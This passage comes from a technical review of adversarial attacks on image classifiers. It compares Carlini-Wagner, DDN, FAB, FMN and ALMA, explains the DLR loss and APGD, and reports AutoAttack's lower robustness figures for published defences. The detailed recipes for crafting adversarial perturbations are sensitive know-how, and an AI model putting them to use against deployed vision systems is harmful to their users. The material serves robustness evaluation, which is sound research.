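| DDN | cross-entropy | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 9 × 10,000; also 4 × 25 and 1 × 100 | 100, 300 or 1,000 iterations |
| FAB | differences of logits | 3 MNIST, 3 CIFAR-10 | 40 × 10,000 | 100 iterations from up to 100 starts |
| FMN | CW loss, sign reversed | 4 MNIST, 3 CIFAR-10 | 9 × 250 | 1,000 iterations per run |
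| ALMA | DLR loss, sign reversed | 4 MNIST, 3 CIFAR-10, 3 ImageNet | 9 × 1,000 and 9 × 10,000 | 100 or 1,000 iterations |

The DDN experiment shows how much the baseline's budget matters. The next table gives median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on ordinary networks. All success rates were at least 99.4%, and both the full Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN with 1,000 iterations reached 100%.

| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner 4 × 25 | Carlini-Wagner 1 × 100 | Carlini-Wagner 9 × 10,000 | DDN 100 | DDN 1,000 |
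|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.740 | 1.641 | 1.412 | 1.451 | 1.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.162 | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | 1.338 | 0.959 | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

With 100 iterations each, DDN's ImageNet perturbations are about a third as long as Carli­ni-Wagner's. Against the full Carlini-Wagner attack, DDN's advantage shrinks to about 20%, and on MNIST Carlini-Wagner is slightly better. Rony and colleagues tuned the step size and starting c of the short Carlini-Wagner runs for each dataset but kept DDN's settings fixed, so the short runs are a fair test of speed. They are weak evidence of how small Carlini-Wagner's perturbations get when the attack has time to finish. For the hardest targets on MNIST, the single run with a fixed c succeeded on 31.7% of images, while the full attack succeeded on all of them.

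DDN is clearly much faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack. Running 100 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet images took about ten minutes, compared with 35 hours for Carlini-Wagner. DDN is less consistent at finding closer adversarial examples. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the full Carlini-Wagner attack found slightly closer examples, with an average distance of 0.280 compared with 0.287 for DDN with 1,000 iterations. DDN appears clearly better in targeted attacks on ImageNet, at 0.84 compared with 0.96, but Rony and colleagues took the 0.96 from Carlini and Wagner's paper instead of running the attack on the same images.

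Croce and Hein gave Carlini-Wagner the largest budget of the four attacks and found almost no difference between it and FAB on ordinary networks. The average distance over successful attacks was 1.01 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.00 for FAB on MNIST, and 0.21 for both on CIFAR-10. The paper compares distances and robust accuracy but does not list medians or success rates.

The ALMA experiment includes both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and reports the geometric mean over the networks for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, both attacks succeeded every time, with median distances of 0.40 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.38 for ALMA with 1,000 iterations. On ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner had a median of 0.57 and a success rate of 99.83%, while ALMA had a median of 0.35 and a success rate of 100%. Carlini-Wagner's medians were the same with 9 × 1,000 iterations as with 9 × 10,000. The shorter run still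 took more than 7,000 forward passes per image, compared with 1,000 for ALMA.

On LPIPS, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with 9 × 1,000 iterations did better than ALMA on CIFAR-10 (0.0047 against 0.0060). Rony and colleagues write that this version matches or beats ALMA on both datasets, but in their own ImageNet results ALMA did better (0.0113 against 0.0207).

### Short runs and repeated runs

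FMN's comparison is the one most likely to flatter the new attack. Pintor and colleagues cut Carlini-Wagner to 250 iterations for each value of c, one fortieth of the usual number, and compared all attacks at 1,000 queries, meaning forward passes through the network. They report results for the best settings on each image and for one setting across the whole dataset. The medians for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 1,000 images are:

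| Network | Carlini-Wagner, best per image | FMN, best per image | Carlini-Wagner, one setting | FMN, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 4.22 | 1.23 | 5.15 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, ℓ2-trained | 2.78 | 2.50 | 3.71 | 2.61 |
| MNIST, provably trained | none | 0.94 | none | 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained with extra data | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
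| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

"Provably trained" refers to a training method that gives mathematical guarantees of robustness to small ℓ∞ changes. Pintor and colleagues count a failed attack as an infinite distance, so a missing median means the attack failed on at least half of the images. They don't list success rates for this comparison.

The "best per image" columns took more computation than the figure of 1,000 queries suggests, because each attack ran 10 to 16 times on every image. FMN's runs covered several step sizes and two starting points, one of them an image that was already misclassified. The single-setting columns are closer to how people use an attack, and in them FMN's advantage on CIFAR-10 ranges from 8% to 26%. Part of the difference is that Carlini-Wagner is more sensitive to its settings. Using one setting for all images instead of the best for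 each raised its median on the first CIFAR-10 network by 28%, but raised FMN's by only 10%.

FMN saves time over Carlini-Wagner because it needs fewer queries. It came within 10% of its final distance after 16 queries, while Carlini-Wagner took 110 to come within 10% of its own. Each FMN query took slightly longer on the ordinary MNIST network, at 4.46 milliseconds compared with 4.22. DDN, which also uses an adaptive radius, was about as good as FMN under ℓ2 and found closer examples on the provably trained network, with a median distance of 0.79 compared with 0.94. Pintor and colleagues therefore claim a clear improvement only for the sparse norms and describe FMN as competitive with the best attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

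### Robust networks on which Carlini-Wagner failed

The largest differences come from a few robust MNIST networks, and a short budget explains only part of them. One is the ℓ∞-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released, which several of these papers use. On this network, the full Carlini-Wagner attack reached a median distance of 2.11 in the DDN experiment, half the 4.22 it reached with a shorter budget in the FMN comparison. That is still about 70% larger than FMN's median of 1.23.

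On the same network, Croce and Hein found that Carlini-Wagner left 64.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while FAB left 15.6% with a single start and 0.2% with 100 starts. Restarts therefore account for only a small part of the gap. Anyone relying on Carlini-Wagner alone would have concluded that the network had substantial ℓ2 robustness at a distance where nearly every image has an adversarial example.

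Croce and Hein's average distances, 1.76 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.12 for FAB, count only successful attacks, so they understate how badly Carlini-Wagner failed. The model still classified 46.8% of images correctly under Carlini-Wagner at a budget of 3. The average could be as low as 1.76 only if the attack found no adversarial example at any distance for more than a quarter of the images. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues list failure with no distance limit as a warning sign.

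This one network also accounts for most of the gap between the two attacks in Croce and Hein's summary. Across six networks and five budgets each, the average ℓ2 robust accuracy was 45.1% under Carlini-Wagner and 35.6% under FAB with 100 starts. Without the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, the averages are 40.9% and 39.6%. FAB with 100 starts was slower, taking 1,613 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images compared with 944 for Carlini-Wagner. With ten starts, FAB took 161 seconds and still averaged 36.4% across all six networks, so the claim that FAB is both faster and stronger depends on the ten-start version.

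ALMA's MNIST results contain a similar distortion. The paper's table lists a success rate of only 40.2% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 100% for ALMA. The figure is a geometric mean over four networks. Carlini-Wagner succeeded on only 3% of images on the one provably trained network, so its success rate on the other three must have averaged roughly 95%. The attack did fail on the provably trained network, and more computation barely helped, since ten times as many iterations raised the overall figure from 40.19% to 40.20%.

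The reason the attack gets stuck is less clear. Croce and Hein attribute PGD's failure on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network to gradient masking, and FAB's success to its use of the gradient's direction and not its size. This can't fully explain why Carlini-Wagner gets stuck, because its optimizer, Adam, also largely cancels the gradient's size. To explain FMN's weaker results on some robust networks, Pintor and colleagues suggest that these networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original image, which would slow any attack that starts there.

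Agreement between two quite different attacks can also be misleading, because both may greatly overestimate robustness. In 2018, Rony and colleagues tested the same ℓ∞-trained network at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Accuracy was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner, 69.9% under DDN, and 67.3% when they used the closest adversarial example that any of three attacks found for each image. FAB later reduced accuracy at this budget to 12.2%.

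Rony and colleagues compared the 67.3% with the accuracy of their own MNIST network, which they had trained adversarially with DDN, an attack fast enough to make such training practical. They reported 87.2% at the same budget. Later attacks reduced the distances for this network far less than for Mądry and colleagues' network, with a median of 2.55 in the original paper and 2.50 under FMN. The advantage of Rony and colleagues' network was therefore larger than they measured, though they had trained it against ℓ2 changes and Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs against ℓ∞ changes.

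### Sparse changes and other solvers

The elastic-net attack, EAD, was an early extension of Carlini-Wagner to ℓ1. It adds a multiple of ‖δ‖₁ to the original objective and resets very small changes to zero after each step, but it still searches for the constant c. In Rony and colleagues' ALMA experiment, EAD with 9 × 1,000 iterations had a median ℓ1 distance of 5.44 on CIFAR-10, against 3.69 for ALMA and 3.54 for FMN. But Croce and Hein found that EAD's average distance was slightly shorter than FAB's on both of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, at 5.79 against 6.03 and 7.94 against 8.05.

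A small ℓ1 distance can come from a few large changes or many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how far FMN and two other ℓ1 attacks could change any single colour value. On one CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ1 budget of 4, a limit of 16/255 reduced FMN's success rate only from 96.0% to 92.3%, so most of its successes did not require large changes to individual values.

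The primal-dual attacks PDGD and PDPGD treat the problem as a game between the perturbation and the penalty weight, both of which change at every step, much as in ALMA. The perturbation changes to lower the combined objective, and the penalty weight rises while the image is still correctly classified. PDPGD adds an update for norms, such as ℓ1 and ℓ0, that are not differentiable everywhere.

σ-zero, an attack for ℓ0, replaces the count of changed values with the smooth sum Σ δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ). With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent can reduce this sum directly, and the attack resets the smallest changes to zero as it runs.

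Scionis and colleagues combine existing minimum-norm attacks instead of proposing a new one. Their method gives some attacks only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because longer runs rarely find smaller perturbations.

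## The difference-of-logits-ratio loss and the problem it solves

Researchers soon used the difference of logits from the Carlini-Wagner attack without the rest of the algorithm. A fixed-budget attack maximises a loss within a set budget rather than minimising the perturbation, so it doesn't need the distance term, the constant c or the search for c. The CW loss, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, suits this purpose because it is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong answer, whereas no single value of cross-entropy marks the boundary.

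### Two attacks called "CW"

Mądry and colleagues used the CW loss this way when they tested their adversarially trained networks, and it made a slightly weaker attack than cross-entropy. They ran PGD on it at the same budgets as their other attacks and labelled the results "CW". On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 intensity levels, 30 steps on the CW loss left 46.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for 20 steps on cross-entropy. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, 40 steps left 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for 40 steps on cross-entropy. A version with κ = 50, labelled "CW+", left 93.9%.

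The label now has two meanings. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, use "CW-20" for 20 steps of PGD on the CW loss. The defence paper *MadNet* (2019) describes the original minimum-norm formulation, with the constant c and the function f. Both uses cite Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, so readers can't tell from the citation which one a table refers to, but they usually can from the settings. A step count and a budget ε indicate the loss inside PGD, while c and a number of binary search steps indicate the minimum-norm attack.

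Confusing CW-20 with the full Carlini-Wagner attack can mislead readers about how thoroughly a defence was tested. CW-20 computes 20 gradients per image, while the full attack can compute tens of thousands. Their results also mean different things. If CW-20 leaves 50% accuracy, half the images survived a weak attack at one perturbation budget. The full attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, with no limit on distance, so if it fails on half the images, the attack itself is not working properly.

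### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

The DLR loss came out of a problem with cross-entropy. For an image with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇ₓz_i

Following this gradient lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others, each in proportion to its probability. When p_y is close to 1, the whole gradient is close to 0, and the computer may round it to 0, as it did on the distilled networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the scale of the logits alone can cause this.

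Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the loss is 0.143. If every logit is 100 times larger, the loss and its gradient both round to zero. Multiplying by only 10 removes part of the gradient. The second probability, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, stays nonzero, but the correct class's probability p_y rounds to 1, so the term that lowers that class's logit becomes zero.

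Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues trained. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of ℓ∞ PGD on cross-entropy each time, with ε = 0.031 and 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made it much more effective. In separate runs on the whole test set with the original logits, PGD on cross-entropy left 78.94% accuracy at all three step sizes, barely below the network's 81.30% on unmodified images. We would expect step size to make no difference if most images had no gradient to follow. PGD on the CW loss left about 40% accuracy.

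Scale also affects cross-entropy when nothing rounds to zero. Because the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, the gradient can also be written as

∇ₓCE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i·(∇ₓz_i − ∇ₓz_y)

The attack therefore pushes the input towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the second class gets 88% of the weight. If every logit is 100 times smaller, it gets only 50.5%, so the attack no longer concentrates on the wrong class with the highest logit. If the logits are larger and the arithmetic is exact, nearly all the weight goes to the second class, and the direction approaches that of the CW loss.

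Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, took a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and multiplied its logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The network's measured accuracy under PGD changed markedly, although the scaling did not change the class it predicted for any given input.

### Dividing by a second difference

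Croce and Hein wanted a loss with the same freedom as the classifier's decision, which stays the same if someone adds a constant to every logit or multiplies them all by a positive number. The CW loss already passes the first test, because the constant cancels in a difference, but it doubles when the logits double. The DLR loss divides it by another difference of logits:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

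Here π sorts the logits from largest to smallest, so z_π1 is the largest and z_π3 the third largest. A constant added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a factor common to all the logits cancels in the ratio.

The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio always 1 or −1, leaving the loss with no useful gradient. The DLR loss therefore needs at least three classes. It is also undefined when the three largest logits are equal, in which case *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) sets it to 0.

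When the network classifies the image correctly, z_y is the largest logit and the loss lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the second- and third-largest logits are equal, and 0 when the two largest are equal. When the network misclassifies the image, the loss is positive. It is at most 1 if the correct class ranks second, exactly 1 if it ranks third, and can be larger if it ranks lower.

The next table compares the three losses on the same example, in which the first class is correct. The slopes show how fast each loss changes with each of the three logits.

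| Loss | Value at 5, 3, 1 | Slopes at 5, 3, 1 | Value at 500, 300, 100 | Slopes at 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| CW | −2 | −1, 1, 0 | −200 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.125, 0.25, −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.00125, 0.0025, −0.00125 |

To get the gradient with respect to the pixels, the attacker multiplies each slope by the gradient of the corresponding logit, which is 100 times larger in the rescaled network. The pixel gradient of the CW loss is therefore also 100 times larger, the DLR loss's is unchanged, and only cross-entropy gives the attacker no usable gradient.

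### The targeted form

An untargeted attack on the CW or DLR loss pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and this class can change from step to step. A targeted attack chooses a class t and keeps to it. Replacing max_{i≠y} z_i with z_t in the DLR formula would cause a problem when t ranks third. On a correctly classified image, z_π1 would be z_y and z_π3 would be z_t, so the numerator and the denominator would be the same difference:

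−(z_y − z_t) / (z_y − z_t) = −1

With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, this loss is −1. If the target's logit rises to 1.5, it is still −1, so the attacker gets no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore changed the denominator:

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

In the example, the loss now rises from −0.889 to −0.824. Using the fourth logit alone would have caused the same problem for targets that rank fourth. The average avoids both cases, but the targeted form then needs at least four classes.

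Croce and Hein ran the targeted form of the loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, and compared it with the untargeted form started from five random points. The targeted form gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, by as much as 12.5 percentage points. On MNIST, the untargeted form did better on six of nine models. Nine runs use more computation than five, so choosing targets may not account for all of the gain.

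Targeting also helps without the DLR denominator. Gao and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD on the plain difference z_t − z_y for each wrong class t and kept the most successful result. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this succeeded on 51.36% of images, compared with 49.13% for the untargeted CW loss and 48.27% for cross-entropy. They argue that the untargeted loss uses only one wrong class at each step, so the attack can miss another that would be easier to reach in the end. However, the targeted attack had more runs in this comparison.

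### Three losses on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the CW loss and the untargeted DLR loss on 43 published models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They maximised each loss with PGD, PGD with momentum and APGD, their version of PGD that sets the step size automatically. Every attack had 100 iterations and five random starts, and they ran both PGD and PGD with momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The table shows the average robust accuracy for APGD and for PGD with momentum at step size ε/4, the PGD variant that most often gave the lowest accuracy.

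| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The CW and DLR losses both beat cross-entropy by four to six points. They differ from each other by much less, and only with APGD. Croce and Hein recommend the DLR loss mainly for its worst-case performance. When they compared the best attack for each loss on each model, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. On the six models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

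The averages depend heavily on a few models. Here are the APGD results for six of them, including two networks by Wang and Zhang, one by Zhang and Xu, and one that Pang and colleagues trained with a new loss but without adversarial training.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 85.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
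| Wang and Zhang, first | 57.2% | 54.7% | 40.3% |
| Wang and Zhang, second | 67.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% |
| Zhang and Xu | 69.4% | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% |

The DLR loss leads the CW loss by 0.93 points on average, or 40 points in total across the 43 models. Its leads on three networks, by Wang and Zhang and by Zhang and Xu, add up to about 57 points. Without these networks, the CW loss would be ahead by about 0.4 points on average. Under APGD, the CW loss gave the lower accuracy on at least 31 of the 43 models, usually by a small margin. The DLR loss therefore makes the attack slightly weaker on most models but protects against a large error on a few.

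Cross-entropy's poor average has a similar cause. About three quarters of its deficit against the CW loss comes from one MNIST model and the networks by Pang and colleagues and by Atzmon and colleagues. On Mądry and colleagues' network, cross-entropy was the best of the three losses, which agrees with their results.

### Scale as an explanation for the CW loss's failures

Later papers often attribute the DLR loss's advantage over the CW loss to its scale invariance. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), for example, credits Croce and Hein with observing that the CW loss's dependence on scale can cause severe failures on models with exceptionally large logits. Croce and Hein make a weaker claim, that extreme rescaling could in principle be used to mask the CW loss's gradient. They separately report that the DLR loss has less severe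 failures, but they do not show that scale invariance is the reason.

Rescaling the logits by a constant can't explain these failures. Multiplying every logit by a positive number a also multiplies the gradient of the CW loss by a, which leaves the sign of each entry unchanged. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the signs, so it takes the same steps and produces the same images. APGD also checks whether the loss has risen, but multiplying all the losses by a doesn't affect that. Under ℓ2, Croce and Hein divide each gradient by its length, so a cancels. The factor would matter only if it made the numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent.

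The results also suggest that large logits do not explain why the CW loss sometimes does worse than the DLR loss. The CW loss did better than the DLR loss on Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose logits are large enough to erase the cross-entropy gradient. The CW loss did worst relative to the DLR loss on the second network by Wang and Zhang, where cross-entropy was only four points behind the CW loss. If large logits had erased the cross-entropy gradient on that network, cross-entropy should have been far worse than the CW loss, as it was on Atzmon and colleagues' network.

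Croce and Hein's comparison of step sizes suggests a different problem. On the networks by Wang and Zhang and by Zhang and Xu, PGD without momentum worked best with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range in one step. On most other models, steps of this size did worse than smaller ones. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such large steps as an informed random search, and think these defences probably reshape the loss so that ordinary gradient steps work badly. Dividing the logits by a constant would not remove this form of gradient masking.

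Scale invariance could still help if the scale of the logits varies from image to image. Suppose a perturbation halves the logits from 5, 3 and 1 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The CW loss rises from −2 to −1, while the DLR loss stays at −0.5. An attack on the CW loss can therefore make apparent progress just by shrinking all the logits, which an attack on the DLR loss can't do. The comparison measured only robust accuracy, so we don't know whether this happened on the three networks.

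Even a constant factor in the loss matters in minimum-norm attacks that add a penalty to the distance. Rony and colleagues therefore had a more direct reason to use the DLR loss in ALMA than an evaluator has in ℓ∞ PGD.

### What the denominator adds to the gradient

The denominator also changes the direction of the attack, because z_π1 and z_π3 depend on the image too. For a correctly classified image, let q be the DLR loss with its sign reversed, which lies between 0 and 1. Apart from a positive factor, the gradients of the two losses are:

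CW: ∇ₓz_π2 − ∇ₓz_y

DLR: ∇ₓz_π2 − (1 − q)·∇ₓz_y − q·∇ₓz_π3

Both losses push the second-largest logit up. The CW loss also pushes the correct class's logit down, while the DLR loss splits this downward push, with a fraction q going to the third-largest logit and the rest to the correct class's. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, q is 0.5 and each gets half. With logits of 5, 1.1 and 1, q is 0.975, so the attack mainly separates the second class from the third and hardly lowers the correct class's logit. As the image approaches the decision boundary, q falls to 0 and the two losses push the logits in the same direction.

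Croce and Hein intended the denominator to favour images on which the two largest logits are nearly equal and the third is clearly lower. But the loss can rise without any progress towards a misclassification. If the logits change from 5, 3 and 1 to 5, 3 and 0, the DLR loss rises from −0.5 to −0.4, although the gap between the top two is still 2. If they change instead to 5, 3.2 and 2.5, the gap shrinks to 1.8 but the DLR loss falls to −0.72. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) also observes that the DLR loss adds only the third class to the CW loss and leaves out all the lower-ranked ones.

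Changing the direction can help when the CW loss points the wrong way. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows that this can happen when one of the loss's two terms has a much larger gradient than the other. In its example with a single input value, raising the wrong class's logit and lowering the correct class's logit require moving in opposite directions. The correct class's term has the larger gradient, so the attack moves to a point that the network still classifies correctly. Rescaling the logits doesn't help because it multiplies both terms equally. The DLR loss reduces the weight on the correct class's term, multiplying it by 1 − q, which could let the other term decide the direction. This might explain the DLR loss's large gains on the networks by Wang and Zhang, but confirming it would take an experiment on those networks.

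On other networks the extra term seems to weaken the attack. Croce and Hein attacked Atzmon and colleagues' network using PGD without momentum. With a step size of ε/10, accuracy fell to 40.4% under the CW loss and 57.5% under the DLR loss. With a step size of 2ε, the figures were 42.3% and 44.6%, so the attack was much more sensitive to step size under the DLR loss.

Gao and colleagues tested the denominator more directly. They ran 20 steps of targeted PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and changed only how they rescaled the difference z_t − z_y. The table shows how many of the 10,000 test images each version successfully attacked.

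| Rescaling of the logit difference | Images broken |
|---|---|
| None | 5,219 |
| Difference of softmax probabilities instead of logits | 5,172 |
| Divided by z_y | 5,165 |
| Divided by z_y + z_t | 5,165 |
| Divided by the gap between the largest and smallest logits | 5,121 |
| Divided by the targeted DLR denominator | 5,078 |
| Difference of sigmoids instead of logits | 4,820 |

The targeted DLR loss broke only two images that the plain difference missed, and missed 143 that the plain difference broke. Dividing by the gap between the largest and smallest logits gives the same invariance to shifts and scale, but it broke 43 more images than dividing by the DLR denominator, so the choice of denominator also matters. The experiment covers one ordinary adversarially trained network. The CW loss usually did slightly better on such networks in Croce and Hein's comparison too, but the experiment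 didn't test any of the few networks where the DLR loss had a large lead.

The DLR loss's weakness may come partly from its first step, when the image is usually far from the boundary and q can be close to 1. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used cross-entropy for APGD's initial gradient and the DLR loss for the rest of the attack. On one recent CIFAR-10 network, this reduced robust accuracy from 68.23% with the DLR loss alone to 67.67%, in almost the same time. The opposite order gave 69.55%. The targeted DLR attack reached 67.29% but took about seven times as long. Starting with cross-entropy improved on the DLR loss alone in all twelve comparisons.

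Al-Najjar and Jelasity also ran cross-entropy alone on eight of these networks, and the DLR loss beat it on every one. Under ℓ∞, its lead was about 2 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks, more than 4 on both CIFAR-100 networks, and nearly 5 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The larger lead on datasets with more classes is consistent with the way cross-entropy spreads its gradient across all the wrong classes. The DLR loss can therefore be a better choice than cross-entropy even on networks where the gradient has not vanished.

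## AutoAttack's test of fifty published models and the RobustBench ranking

The DLR loss removes one cause of a weak attack, but an evaluator who uses it still has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a second attack in case the first one fails. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to make such choices again for every defence. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guide could evaluate their defences badly, and blamed the lack of a protocol that works reliably without tuning. They proposed AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose. They ran it on more than fifty published models and compared the results with the figures in the original papers.

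### How APGD chooses its step size

PGD normally uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran a version with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four well-known adversarially trained networks, trying seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. With every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best value APGD reached, so more iterations don't necessarily make PGD a stronger attack.

APGD starts with large steps, which let it explore the whole allowed set, and shortens them when progress slows. The user sets only the number of iterations, N. Each iteration works as follows:

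1. Take a gradient step of size η from the current image x_k and project the result onto the allowed set, as in PGD. Call this point u.
2. Combine the step with the previous move: x_{k+1} = P( x_k + 0.75·(u − x_k) + 0.25·(x_k − x_{k−1}) ), where P is the projection.
3. If the new image has the highest loss so far, save it.
4. At a checkpoint, decide whether to halve η. After halving it, continue from the saved image.

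The last term in step 2 is the momentum. Suppose ε is 8 intensity levels and the previous iteration raised a pixel from its original value to the upper limit, +8. If the gradient now changes sign, a step of 2ε, or 16 levels, would take the pixel to −8. With momentum, the pixel moves to 8 − 12 + 2 = −2 instead. Croce and Hein wanted this damping because the early steps are so large.

The step size η starts at 2ε, and the first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the last by 3% of N, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

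- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve η at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised the loss for η to stay the same. The second condition catches a search that makes no progress but still satisfies the 75% rule, which could happen if it gained a little on three steps out of four and lost it all on the fourth. If APGD halves η at every checkpoint, the last steps have size ε/64, or an eighth of an intensity level when ε is 8 levels.

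Small steps search only the area around the current image, so before taking them, APGD returns to the best image it has found. A larger budget also lengthens the exploration. With N = 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

On the same four networks, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations, and almost always lowered robust accuracy further. In the comparison of losses on 43 models, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss. This is a demanding comparison because an evaluator would have to run all six versions to know which was best for a given model.

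### Four attacks with different weaknesses

APGD can still fail if its gradients are useless, so AutoAttack combines two versions of it with two other attacks.

| Component | Effort per image | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | widely used loss, and the best one against randomised defences |
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | still has a gradient when large logits erase that of cross-entropy |
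| Targeted FAB | 9 targets, 100 iterations each | looks for the smallest perturbation and works on some models that mask gradients |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | uses no gradients |

On CIFAR-10 the nine targets cover every wrong class, but on ImageNet they cover only the nine highest-scoring of the 999 wrong classes. The targeted version of FAB keeps the computation manageable on datasets with that many classes.

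Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed *Square Attack* for an attacker who sees the class scores but not the gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives this loss as the CW loss with its sign reversed. Every step uses the full perturbation budget, and the squares shrink on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). AutoAttack follows a schedule meant for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, so the later reductions never happen. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on ImageNet their attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than a then-recent ℓ∞ black-box attack.

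AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. This protects against one attack failing completely, and it also helps when two equally strong attacks break different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 5 out of ten and another breaks images 2 to 6, each alone leaves 50% robust accuracy, but together they leave 40%.

An image that no attack breaks requires 1,900 iterations across the three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries. AutoAttack runs the attacks one after another, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so testing a weak model takes much less time than testing a robust one.

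Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions partly by comparing them with the untargeted ones on the same models they used for the main evaluation, so the results are not a fully independent test of the ensemble. The choice matters little for the largest corrections, though. Zhang and Xu's paper claimed 68.7% robust accuracy for its network, but untargeted FAB alone lowered that to 40.36%, and the ensemble lowered it to 36.45%.

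### What happened to the published figures

The evaluation covered 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 6 for ℓ2. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about 4 percentage points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points and 8 of those by more than 30. Six models had robust accuracy of about 1% or less under AutoAttack.

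The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in their own test, which used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image.

The next table gives robust accuracy for five of the models. The first four are CIFAR-10 networks, and the last is an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained so that they could prove its robustness.

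| Network | Unmodified images | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published |
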